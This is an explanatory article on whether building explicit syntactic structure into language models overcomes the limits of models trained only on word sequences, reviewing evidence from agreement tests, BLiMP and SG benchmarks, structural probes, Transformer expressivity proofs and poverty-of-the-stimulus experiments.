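# Can explicit syntactic structure overcome the limits of language models trained only on word sequences?

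## What must a language model learn that word sequences do not show?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Almost all current ones are neural networks first trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. At each position in a passage, the network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the network's parameters so that the token that actually came next would get a higher probability. After billions of predictions the network can write fluent prose, although no one has told it which words form a phrase or which noun is the subject of a verb. A *sequence-only model* is one trained this way, with no grammatical annotation in its training text and no component for building structure.

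Linguists describe sentences as phrases nested inside larger phrases. Since about 2000, some researchers have tried to build this structure into the model itself, for instance with *syntactic language models*, which predict a sentence together with its syntax tree. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) restates their premise that standard models process text as flat sequences and leave the phrases implicit. It is much less clear whether explicit structure removes a real limit or only gives a model early what it would have learned from more text.

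### One sentence and its two trees

An English verb agrees in number with its subject. In *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*, the verb is *are* because the subject's main noun, *keys*, is plural, even though the noun nearest the verb, *cabinet*, is singular. A learner that had picked up the rule "agree with the most recent noun" would write *is*. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, call a noun like *cabinet* an agreement attractor. They also point out that any number of words can separate a subject from its verb. One of their examples puts ten words between *building* and *is*.

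A *constituency tree* groups the words into nested phrases. In brackets, with S for sentence, NP for noun phrase, VP for verb phrase and PP for prepositional phrase, the tree is:

```
(S (NP The keys
       (PP to (NP the cabinet)))
   (VP are
       (PP on (NP the table))))
```

The verb phrase combines with the whole noun phrase *The keys to the cabinet*, and the main noun of that phrase, *keys*, determines the form of the verb. *Cabinet* is nested two phrases deeper and does not affect the verb. Two rules produce the subject. A noun phrase consists of a determiner and a noun, optionally followed by a prepositional phrase, and a prepositional phrase consists of a preposition followed by a noun phrase. Because these rules can be applied repeatedly, the subject can be extended indefinitely (*the keys to the cabinet in the office on the corner*), and *keys* will still determine the form of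 the verb.

A *dependency tree* does without phrases and links each word to the word it depends on:

```
are  → keys (subject)
keys → The
keys → to  → cabinet → the
are  → on  → table   → the
```

Here *keys* is one link from the verb and *cabinet* is three, although *cabinet* is next to the verb in the sentence. Linguists have built rival theories on the two kinds of tree. Kulmizev and Nivre (2021) warn in *Schrödinger's Tree* that converting one kind to the other is usually heuristic and loses information.

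The text contains neither tree, only what Kulmizev and Nivre call *coding properties*, which are devices such as word order, function words and inflection that partly encode the structure. English marks subject and object mainly by position, whereas Finnish marks them with case endings and has fairly free word order. These devices do not always determine a single tree. *She saw the man with the telescope* has one tree in which *with the telescope* modifies *saw* and another in which it modifies *the man*.

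### The argument for building structure in

In 2015 Everaert, Huybregts and colleagues, in *Structures, Not Strings*, argued that the rules of human language operate on hierarchical structure and ignore linear order, even though order would be much simpler to compute with. Designers of language models took a practical worry from this tradition. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Neurons*, hoped that a bias towards trees would improve generalisation and reduce the need for training data. Sartran, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Grammars*, noted that Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, succeed without the explicit hierarchy that decades of linguistic research had taken to be necessary, and asked how much better they might do with it. Put as a chain of premises, the argument is this:

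1. Text gives a learner words in a certain order, with nothing to mark the phrases.
2. Grammatical rules such as agreement depend on the phrases.
3. Any finite body of text fits more than one rule, and some of the rules that fit are wrong ones about word position.
4. A model with no bias towards phrase structure must therefore recover the hierarchy from scratch.
5. Recovering it takes a great deal of text, and where the text leaves the choice open the model may settle on a wrong rule.

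This argument resembles the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument in linguistics, which infers from the same kind of gap that children are born with knowledge of grammar. The version for machines does not depend on any claim about children.

Few linguists now dispute that sentences have hierarchical structure, even if they disagree about particular trees. Text does not show this structure explicitly, but coding properties such as word order and agreement reveal a good deal about it. Linzen and colleagues trained a small network to predict whether the next verb in a Wikipedia sentence would be singular or plural. The network was wrong in 0.83% of cases when given every preceding word, while a version given only the common nouns was wrong in 4.2%, so the other words, including function words and verbs, provided useful evidence about structure. But the result also suggests a limit to learning from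 text. If the nouns alone are enough to predict the verb's number in around 95% of cases, most sentences cannot teach a learner to prefer the right rule over a simpler one.

The most heated dispute is over what follows from training on strings. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that a model can learn from strings without being limited to representing strings, just as people learn language from sound and nobody concludes that they can represent only acoustic patterns. That seems right, and it refutes the strong claim that sequence-only models cannot have grammar. It does not affect the five premises above, under which a model may find the hierarchy but will need a lot of resources to do so.

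A sequence-only model has no component designed for grammar, but it does not learn entirely from scratch, because it still has some biases. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, found that every architectural feature they varied changed how their networks generalised, including features with no evident connection to hierarchy. General-purpose learning may also be enough to acquire grammar. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) contrasts the nativist position with usage-based theories of language, which hold that a learner can infer structural rules from indirect evidence by tracking regularities in its input.

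Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, stress that humans acquire language from several orders of magnitude less data than large models do. They were replying to Piantadosi's chapter *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2024), which argues that the models undermine strong claims for innateness. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a child hears under 100 million words by age five, while most neural models train on billions. Nobody seriously disputes this gap, but its cause is less clear. A model that reads billions of words also learns facts, rare vocabulary and many styles of writing, so we cannot tell from the word count how much of the reading went toward learning grammar.

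Another complaint is that a model trained on text alone has no contact with the things words refer to. This falls outside the argument here because a syntax tree connects words only to one another.

### Three limits that are easy to confuse

When someone writes that sequence-only models "struggle with syntax", the sentence can mean at least three things.

The claim that a language model cannot learn a rule can be a claim about *representation*, meaning that no setting of the model's parameters would compute the rule. This can sometimes be proved. An n-gram model, which predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words, cannot handle agreement in general, because a subject can always be long enough that its main noun falls outside that window. Recurrent networks, which carry a running summary of everything read so far, have no such fixed window. Futrell and Mahowald cite theoretical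 work on neural sequence models that can in principle implement rich generative systems, and they add that whether a given model does so is an empirical matter.

The claim that word sequences do not show syntactic structure can be a claim about a model's *preference* between rules. If the subject is the noun nearest to the verb in every training sentence, "agree with the subject" and "agree with the nearest noun" fit the data equally well. The model's inductive bias then determines which rule it follows after *the keys to the cabinet*, where the subject is *keys* but the nearest noun is *cabinet*.

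Or it can be a claim about *data*, namely how much text the model needs before it applies the right rule reliably.

Evidence on one of these does not settle another. A proof that Transformers can track nested phrases leaves open whether ordinary training produces a Transformer that does. A model that picks the wrong rule from ambiguous sentences might drop it after seeing a few unambiguous ones. Good grammar in a model trained on a trillion words does not show what the model would have learned from ten million. The ability to represent more languages can even increase the amount of data a model needs. Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, suspect that current models need so much text because their "hypothesis space" is too permissive. On that view, a model that could represent fewer languages would have fewer wrong ones to rule out.

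### Inductive bias and where it comes from

An *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the training data equally well. McCoy and colleagues illustrate it with two learners who hear that a blue triangle is a *blick*. One concludes that the word means "triangle" and the other that it means "blue object". Both conclusions fit what the learners heard, so the difference must come from the learners themselves. A model's bias can help or hurt, depending on whether it suits the language the model has to learn.

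Researchers can bias a language model toward a particular structure through its architecture (the fixed design of the network), its training objective or its data. Shen and colleagues changed the architecture by ranking the memory cells of a recurrent network so that erasing a long-lasting cell also erases all the shorter-lived ones, just as the end of a clause ends every phrase inside it. The training objective can require the model to predict the syntactic tree as well as the words. As an example of using data, *Injecting structural hints* (2023) describes models that train first on artificial sequences with a chosen structure and then on Wikipedia text in English, Japanese or Basque.

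In practice the routes overlap. Wang and colleagues write the tree of *Cats chase mice* as the sequence *(S Cats (VP chase mice VP) S)*, so that an ordinary Transformer can learn to predict both brackets and words. This changes the data and the objective but not the architecture. It also lengthens the sequence from three tokens to seven, which gives the network more computation per word, so any gain might come from the extra computation instead of the grammar.

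### How researchers score the models

*Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen before, so lower is better. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a text of N words as

PPL = p(w₁, w₂, …, w_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a text has four words and the model gives them, each in its context, the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. This calculation is harder for syntactic language models, because the probability of a sentence is the total over all its possible trees. Wang and colleagues add up at most 300 trees proposed by an automatic parser. Leaving trees out can only lower a sentence's estimated probability, so the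 approximation tends to make a syntactic model look worse than it is.

Perplexity reflects grammar along with everything else that makes text predictable. Comparing the probabilities of two unrelated sentences also fails to isolate grammar. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) shows this with GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical *Snails died the old* a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical *The ancient crustaceans expired* about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical sentence is about 64 times more probable because its words are more common.

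A *minimal pair* is two nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical, such as *Many girls insulted themselves* and *Many girls insulted herself*. A model passes the test if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The first three words are the same in both sentences, so their probability cancels out in the comparison. If the model then gives *themselves* a probability of 0.02 and *herself* 0.005, the grammatical sentence is four times as probable and the model passes. It would also pass if the grammatical sentence were only one per cent more probable.

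That pair comes from BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) generated from templates written by linguists. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering 12 areas of English grammar. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing would give 50%. Individual human judges agreed with the intended answers 88.6% of the time, and their majority vote agreed 96.4% of the time. An n-gram model that sees only the last four words scores 61.2%, so a score in the low sixties is not evidence that a model has learned grammar. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes the templates for producing sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that some sentences are odd, such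 as *Sam ran around some glaciers*, but argue that both sentences in such a pair are equally implausible.

The *SG suites* (SG for syntactic generalisation) of Hu and colleagues set a stricter test. There are 34 of them, most with 20 to 30 items, and they compare the model's *surprisal* at a critical word. Surprisal is the negative base-2 logarithm of the word's probability, so a word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. One suite uses sentences like *The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home*. Readers first take *kicked* as the main verb and stumble at *found*, where it turns out that someone kicked the child. Replacing *kicked* with *forgotten*, or adding *who was*, removes the trap. With invented surprisals, one item might look like this:

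| Version | Beginning of the sentence | Surprisal at *found* |
|---|---|---|
| A | The child kicked in the chaos found … | 12 bits |
| B | The child forgotten in the chaos found … | 9 bits |
| C | The child who was kicked in the chaos found … | 8 bits |
| D | The child who was forgotten in the chaos found … | 7 bits |

The model passes the item only if three inequalities hold. *Found* must be less surprising in B than in A (9 < 12) and less surprising in C than in A (8 < 12). The choice of verb must also matter less when *who was* is present, so C minus D must be smaller than A minus B (1 < 3). This model passes, but it would have failed if D had been 4 bits, because C minus D would then have been 4. A model that passes 18 of 24 items scores 75% on the suite, and its SG score is the average over all the suites. Random guessing scores about 25%, so an SG score of 70 is not equivalent to a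 BLiMP score of 70.

Hu and colleagues found that a model with better perplexity does not always have a better SG score. Wang and colleagues' results with 100-million-parameter models trained on BBC news are an example. The sequence-only model had a perplexity of 15.4 and scored 70.8 on BLiMP and 69.8 on the SG suites. A model of the Transformer Grammar type, which predicts trees and restricts its attention to follow them, had a worse perplexity of 16.4 but scored 83.3 on BLiMP and 79.2 on the SG suites.

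## How much syntax do models learn from word sequences alone?

The sequence-only model in that comparison was trained only on plain news text, yet it scored far above chance on BLiMP. Since 2016, researchers have been trying to establish how much syntax models can learn this way.

### Agreement

Linzen and colleagues trained an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network whose memory cells can hold a value across many words, to predict verb number. They also trained an LSTM as an ordinary language model and checked which form of the verb it assigned the higher probability. The language model's error rate was nearly 7%, compared with 0.83% for the first network, and errors were much more common when an attractor stood between the subject and the verb. They concluded that predicting words gives a network too weak a signal for learning such dependencies, and that it needs more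 direct supervision. This is an early version of the argument for building syntactic structure into language models.

The conclusion did not hold up well. In *Colorless Green Recurrent Networks Dream Hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) trained larger and more carefully tuned LSTMs on Wikipedia text in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian. They tested the networks on nonsense sentences, made by replacing the content words with random words of the same category, so that the networks could not rely on meaning. The networks still predicted agreement over long distances reliably, and in Italian they were not far behind human speakers. Transformers do this too. Futrell's lecture *What can language models tell us about language?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-2, which assigns *The keys to the cabinets are rusty* about 3.25 times the probability of *The key to the cabinets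 are rusty*.

Hu et al. (2020) compared the effects of corpus size and architecture by training LSTMs, Transformers and models that predict syntax trees on corpora of 1 million to about 40 million words. Scores on the syntactic generalization (SG) test suites differed far more between architectures than between corpus sizes. The LSTMs scored below both the tree-predicting models and the Transformers, although Transformers have no more grammar built in than LSTMs do. A better general-purpose network may therefore provide some of the apparent benefit of syntactic structure. Forty million words is very little by present standards, so the result does not show that more data stops helping.

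### Strong and weak areas of grammar

Agreement is only one rule, and an easy one to test. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) covers more of syntax, with over 3,000 results from 337 papers that tested Transformer language models. Its cut-off was the end of July 2025.

On BLiMP the models do best at agreement, where the median score is above 85% for every kind. The medians are below 75% for a group of phenomena in which grammar and meaning interact:

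- binding, which decides what a word like *himself* can refer to
- argument structure, meaning which objects a verb can take
- negative polarity items, words such as *ever* that need a negative or similar context
- control and raising, which settle the understood subject of an infinitive
- quantifiers
- islands, which are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot be moved out of

The best model nevertheless matches or beats human performance in seven of the eleven categories. Models also tend to rank in the same order across categories, which suggests that they differ in general syntactic ability rather than in specific strengths.

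These averages describe mostly small, old models. BERT, a 2018 Google model trained to fill in missing words, accounts for 30% of all the results, or 58% with its variants. Graichen and colleagues confirm that larger models and models trained on more text generally score higher on BLiMP, so the average of 72% is a poor guide to how a current commercial system would score. The order of difficulty will probably change less than the scores.

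Their results outside BLiMP cover 113 languages, and here too the amount of available text seems to matter. They found that accuracy was around seven percentage points higher with each step up a published scale of languages' digital resources. The comparison is rough because different studies used different test sentences, but the pattern is what one would expect if models need a great deal of text to learn grammar.

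Linguists have argued most about questions and relative clauses. In *I know what the librarian placed on the wrong shelf*, the word *what* stands early in the sentence and leaves a gap after *placed*. English forbids such gaps inside structures called islands, such as the *after* clause in the ungrammatical *I know what the visitor complained after the librarian placed on the shelf*. Futrell, citing his own work with Wilcox and Levy (2024), reports that models with only weak biases learn several kinds of island but fail on two rarer patterns. One is the *that*-trace effect, by which English allows *Who did you say left?* but not *Who did you say that left?* The other is the parasitic gap, as in *Which articles did you file without reading?*, where the gap after *reading* is possible only because there is another after *file*.

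Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) take the models' failure on parasitic gaps as evidence that they have not acquired the underlying rule. Futrell replies that theories of syntax disagree about whether parasitic gaps require extra mechanisms, so a model could fail on them and still have learned the basic dependency and its islands. The evidence of failure is also mixed. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) cites 2025 work in which many models did poorly on parasitic gaps and *that*-trace effects, but it also cites Johnsen (2025), who found that models further trained to follow instructions gave judgements on parasitic gaps that reflected hierarchical structure.

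### Finding a tree in a model's vectors

A model can score well on minimal pairs without having anything like a tree inside it. Researchers have looked for one in the *hidden vectors*, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each word at each layer. A *probe* is a small separate model trained to predict some property of a word from its vector. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs in new sentences, the vectors must contain information about the difference.

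Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, extended the idea from single words to whole dependency trees. Their probe learns one matrix, B, which it applies to every vector in every sentence. For words i and j with vectors hᵢ and hⱼ, it computes

d(i, j)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

and training adjusts B until this squared distance is as close as possible to the number of links between the two words in the tree. In *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*, the target is 1 for *keys* and *are* and 3 for *cabinet* and *are*.

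It may seem odd to use squared distances, but they suit trees very well. Suppose B sends four of the words to these points:

| Word | Point |
|---|---|
| are | (0, 0, 0) |
| keys | (1, 0, 0) |
| to | (1, 1, 0) |
| cabinet | (1, 1, 1) |

Each link in the tree is a step of length 1 at right angles to the others, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance from *are* to *cabinet* is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the number of links between them. To build a tree for a new sentence, Hewitt and Manning computed the distance between every pair of words and joined the words by the set of links with the smallest total distance. On English news text, this recovered 82.5% of the correct links from the larger version of BERT, ignoring the direction of the links. Linking each word to its neighbour recovered 48.9%.

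Each Transformer layer contains several *attention heads*, which compute, for every word, how much weight to put on each other word. *Emergent linguistic structure in artificial neural networks trained by self-supervision* (Manning, Clark and colleagues, 2020) shows that some of BERT's heads specialise in one grammatical relation. One head connects direct objects to their verbs with about 87% accuracy, although nobody trained it to do so.

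Probe results can mislead because the probe is also trained, on sentences with correct trees. A powerful enough probe could work out the trees by itself from vectors that contain little more than the identity of each word. Hewitt and Manning's own results hinted at this, since their probe still recovered about 60% of the links from the vectors of a network with random, untrained weights.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects what the model has learned or what the probe itself has learned. In a *control task*, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, so that *keys* might always have label 17 and *cabinet* label 4. A probe can only get these labels right by memorising them. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control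 task. When predicting parts of speech from a network called ELMo, a simple linear probe and a small neural network both reached about 97%. But the linear probe's selectivity was 26 points and the neural network's was under 5, so the neural network could have reached its 97% largely by memorising.

### Whether the model uses the structure

Even a highly selective probe shows only that a network's vectors contain syntactic information. The vectors might preserve enough about which words go together to reconstruct a tree, while the layers that predict the next word use little of that information.

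There are signs that probes do not measure the syntactic structure a model uses. Of the 147 probing studies for which Graichen and colleagues recorded an outcome, 85% recovered syntactic information, and the success rate was about the same across phenomena. But when researchers test the behaviour of the same kinds of models, performance varies a lot between phenomena. The two patterns should match better if probes measured the structure that a model uses. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared the two measures directly in 32 models and found that the quality of the syntax that probes recovered did not predict how well a model did on minimal pairs.

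The better test is a *causal intervention*, in which the researcher changes part of the network's internal state while it processes a sentence and checks whether the output changes as predicted. In an experiment Futrell describes, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) identified a vector corresponding to "plural" on an English subject noun. Adding it to the network's internal state changed the verb form, and the same vector also changed verb forms in other languages. Graichen and colleagues describe a similar result by Ferrando and Costa-Jussà (2024), who moved the relevant parts of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, from their Spanish values towards their English ones, and this switched the predicted Spanish verb between singular and plural.

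These experiments are much stronger evidence than a probe because they show that the model relies on an abstract feature of number when it chooses the verb. They do not show how the model decided which noun was the subject, which is the step that needs a syntax tree. Only 19% of the papers in the review use interventions, and 69% look only at English. There is therefore still little evidence on whether sequence-only models compute with phrases.

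### What a Transformer can represent

Hahn (2020), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that a Transformer with a fixed number of layers and heads cannot correctly check whether two types of brackets are matched in strings of every length. Matched brackets are the usual mathematical stand-in for nested phrases, and many readers took this to suggest that Transformers may be unable to compute with phrases beyond some point.

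The reason is fairly intuitive. An attention head combines information from many positions, usually as a weighted average. In a string of ten brackets, each one can carry a lot of weight, but in a string of ten thousand most of them must carry very little. Changing a single bracket can make a correct string incorrect, and the model's output will barely move. (Hahn's strictest proof is for "hard" attention, where a head picks out one position and ignores the rest. For ordinary averaging he showed that the model's confidence in the right answer must shrink as the strings get longer.)

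The link with grammar is easiest to see in agreement. Let a plural noun be an opening round bracket and a plural verb a closing one, and let singular nouns and verbs be square brackets. *The keys that the man holds are lost* becomes `( [ ] )`, which is correctly nested. Now take the ungrammatical *The keys that the man holds and that the woman use is lost*:

| | keys | man | holds | woman | use | is |
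|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | [ | ] | [ | ) | ] |
| Nouns so far | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Verbs so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Counting is not enough to catch the mistake. There is one plural noun and one plural verb, and there are two singular nouns and two singular verbs. A Transformer can catch it in two steps:

1. One layer computes the depth of each word. For a noun, this is the number of nouns so far minus the number of verbs so far. For a verb it is the same difference plus one, so that a verb has the same depth as its own subject. An attention head can do this by averaging over all the earlier words, with +1 for a noun and −1 for a verb, and then correcting for position.
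2. In the next layer, each verb attends to the nearest earlier noun of the same depth and compares the two. *Holds* finds *man*, which is right. *Use* finds *woman* and not *man*, because *woman* is nearer, and a singular noun with a plural verb is an error. *Is* finds *keys*, another error.

Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) proved in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* that two layers are enough for a Transformer to generate such strings if the nesting depth has a fixed limit. Human sentences have such a limit in practice. People hardly ever nest clauses more than two or three deep, so Hahn's theorem concerns strings that human languages rarely, if ever, contain.

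Later work has mostly explained why the proofs seemed to disagree. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2024) traces the differences to assumptions about the type of attention, numerical precision and positional information. Letting the model write out intermediate steps before it answers also makes a large difference, since a Transformer with no limit on such steps can in principle carry out any computation. In *Counting Like Transformers*, Yang and Chiang (2024) defined a small programming language, C-RASP, whose programs count earlier positions that meet a condition and compare the counts. They proved that every C-RASP program can run on a Transformer with ordinary attention. To check brackets of a single type, a program needs only to verify that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the totals are equal at the end.

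Training may not find these solutions. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) reports that small Transformers trained on artificial grammars failed at deep recursion. The paper does not establish whether the networks were unable to represent the grammar or training failed to find suitable parameters, though its authors conjecture that such parameters exist even for a network with two layers and two heads.

Large models also understand sentences less well as nesting deepens. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, built 360 sentences with one to six nested relative clauses, along with 9,720 comprehension questions. Half of the sentences describe plausible events and half describe odd ones with the same structure, such as *The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail*. Without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered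 about 80% of the questions correctly at one level of nesting and between 24% and 52% at six. Plausibility made little difference up to two levels. From the third level on, the models did better on the plausible sentences, by more than nine percentage points at the sixth. This suggests that the models rely on what usually happens in the world when they lose track of the structure.

Accuracy improved when the models could reason at length before answering, which fits the theory about intermediate steps. Six nested clauses are also more than any human reader could follow. Madhusudan and colleagues tested the sentences on people, but their 24 volunteers saw only one sentence each, with at most four levels of nesting, which is too little data for a serious comparison.

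### Asking models to analyse a sentence

Asking a model for the tree would be simpler, but Futrell and Mahowald doubt that this tests grammar, because many competent speakers would be confused by the question and a model may answer it by a different process from the one it uses to write ordinary text. The largest models have also almost certainly trained on linguistics textbooks and sentences paired with their trees, so a good tree may partly reflect explicit grammatical annotation. A correct analysis still shows that the model can apply a grammatical theory to a new sentence.

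Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes (2023), in *Large linguistic models*, a paper they later extended to newer systems, wrote 90 new sentences so that the models could not have seen the answers. They asked for trees in a standard notation, and three graduate students in linguistics marked each one. OpenAI's o1, which reasons step by step before it answers, was far ahead of the three older models:

| Task (30 sentences each) | o1 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 |
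|---|---|---|
| Both trees of an ambiguous sentence | 63% | 33% or less |
| Tree of a sentence with recursion | 87% | about 36% |
| Tree showing a moved word and its original position | 93% | 20% to 27% |

One of the ambiguous sentences was *Eliza wanted her cast out*, where *her cast* may be a plaster cast or *cast out* may mean "expelled". Only o1 drew both structures correctly. It also added a third level of nesting to *The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented*.

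Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion about a later OpenAI model in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*. They tested o3-mini, a smaller system than the full o3, at its highest reasoning setting with 26 prompts, each repeated three times. Some of its mistakes were clear. It accepted *Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts* as grammatical, with *glart* as an invented noun and verb, although the last word has no role in the sentence. When asked for an ungrammatical sentence, it produced a strange but grammatical one. It correctly rejected all 11 ungrammatical sentences but also rejected three of the five grammatical ones, including *John likes Mary's picture of himself*.

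Other items in the study are weaker evidence against the model. The model accepted *More women have finished university than he has* and *The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John*, which is missing a verb. Both are well-known illusions that many English speakers accept on a first reading. Murphy and colleagues did not test human participants for comparison, and they acknowledge that the model's drawing tools may have caused the faulty trees. Their results support the narrower claim that in 2025 a reasoning model could still make elementary errors of analysis and defend them with bad explanations, but they do not support the paper's title.

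Later models have done better on some of these tasks. In September 2025, Language Log's *GPT-5 can parse headlines!* reported that GPT-5 correctly gave both trees for a single test sentence, *They cancelled the ceremony to honor Tom Hanks*. Larger tests use the *labelled attachment score*, the percentage of words for which a parser finds both the right head (the word it depends on) and the right name for the relation. Afridi, Ali and Passarotti (2026), in *POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing*, tested two models with downloadable weights, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen2.5-72B, on the 2,077 test sentences of an English corpus. With three well-chosen examples in the prompt, the models scored 72.4 and 73.2, while Stanza, a conventional parser trained on annotated trees, scored 88.0.

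Part of that gap comes from the labels. Without them, the two models found the right head for 80% and 82% of the words, against 91% for Stanza. *AfriSUD* (2026), which tested models on African languages, shows even more clearly how much scores depend on knowing the annotation scheme's conventions. GPT-5.2 scored 16.5 with no examples and 52.5 with a few, and a handful of sentences is too little to learn a language's syntax from. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 59.2.

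The hardest task so far is writing the grammar itself. In *How Useful are LLMs for Grammar Engineering?*, Lam (2026) asked GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's leading model, to write formal grammars that a computer could use to parse 50 Cantonese sentences and their English counterparts. Given only a Cantonese sentence, the model wrote individual rules correctly 84% of the time, but only 20% of its grammars produced a fully correct analysis of the sentence, and 34% produced an unrecognisable one. Including the target analysis in the prompt raised the fully correct share to 30%, and results were somewhat better in English. When one grammar had to cover three Cantonese sentences at once, none of the ten attempts was fully correct, even with the target analyses supplied. GPT-5.4 could write a plausible rule for almost any construction, but it often failed to make the rules work together.

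## Do sequence models prefer structural rules when the data leave the choice open?

Ordinary text contains at least a few sentences that rule out the wrong grammatical rules, so a model's success after training on it does not show which rule the model would choose without those sentences. To find out, researchers train networks on sentences that fit two rules and then test them on sentences where the rules predict different answers. The method comes from a long-running argument about how children learn grammar.

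### The poverty of the stimulus

English speakers turn *The zebra does chuckle* into a question by moving the auxiliary verb *does* to the front. A child who hears many such pairs could conclude that the main verb's auxiliary moves, or simply that the first auxiliary in the sentence moves. The two rules differ only when another auxiliary comes before the main one, as in *My unicorn who doesn't sing does move*:

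| Rule | Resulting question |
|---|---|
| Move the main verb's auxiliary | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |
| Move the first auxiliary | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? |

With RC for relative clause, the tree of the original sentence is:

```
(S (NP My unicorn (RC who doesn't sing))
   (VP does move))
```

The first auxiliary, *doesn't*, is inside the subject. To find *does*, a speaker has to treat *My unicorn who doesn't sing* as a single phrase, however long it is, and take the auxiliary of the verb phrase that follows.

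The linguist Noam Chomsky claimed that children rarely hear such questions, yet everyone who learns English ends up moving the main verb's auxiliary. He inferred that children must have an innate bias towards rules about phrases, which is known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Crain and Nakayama (1987) found that children do consistently follow the phrase rule. Pullum and Scholz (2002) disputed Chomsky's first claim, arguing that children's input does contain the decisive sentences. Other researchers have accepted that children prefer the phrase rule but traced this to a general preference for simple explanations, to word statistics or to knowledge of meaning.

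McCoy and colleagues turned the argument into a test for neural networks, using a small grammar with 75 words to generate the training data. In half of the 100,000 training items, the network must copy a statement, and in the other half it must turn a statement into a question. In the question items, a relative clause never follows the subject, so both rules give the same answer. For example, *My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait* becomes *Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?* under either rule. The copying items do include sentences like *My unicorn who doesn't sing does move*, so the network has seen this sentence type but has never had to turn it into a question.

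The networks are then tested on exactly those questions, and the score is the percentage of them that a network begins with the main verb's auxiliary. Most networks began with one of the two auxiliaries over 98% of the time, so a score of 0% means that the network learned the wrong rule and consistently moved the first auxiliary.

McCoy and colleagues added a second task to check whether a preference carried over to other parts of grammar. The network has to put *My zebra by the yaks swam* into the present tense. The verb is *swims* if it agrees with the subject and *swim* if it agrees with the nearest noun. The training sentences again fit both rules.

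### Networks with trees built in

McCoy and colleagues used recurrent networks with an encoder that reads the input sentence and a decoder that writes the output. Some of these networks followed a syntax tree instead of the word order. A tree-shaped encoder combines the vectors of two neighbouring parts into one vector for the phrase they form, and repeats this up the tree until a single vector represents the whole sentence. A tree-shaped decoder does the reverse, splitting each phrase vector in two until it reaches the words.

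They trained 100 copies of each network from different random starting points. The table gives the median scores for networks based on the GRU (gated recurrent unit), a simpler relative of the LSTM:

| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRU | 1% | 4% |
| Ordinary GRU, with brackets marking the phrases in its input and output | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-shaped GRU, with trees that ignore the grammar and always branch to the right | 5% | 7% |
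| Tree-shaped GRU, with correct trees | 99% | 94% |

Only the network with correct trees in both encoder and decoder reliably followed the phrase rule. A network with a tree only in the encoder scored 13% on questions. One with a tree only in the decoder scored 90%, but that score means little because the network produced no correct sentences even on items like those in its training data. The network of Shen and colleagues, which receives no trees but has memory cells that imitate nested phrases, scored 5% on both tasks.

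When McCoy and colleagues trained the tree-shaped networks on questions that unambiguously followed the first-auxiliary rule, the networks learned it perfectly. Their structure had therefore given them a preference that clear data could override.

The result for brackets matters for syntactic language models because many of them receive their trees as brackets in the text. Although the brackets here contained all the information in the correct trees, they raised the score on questions only to 35% and did not improve the score on tense.

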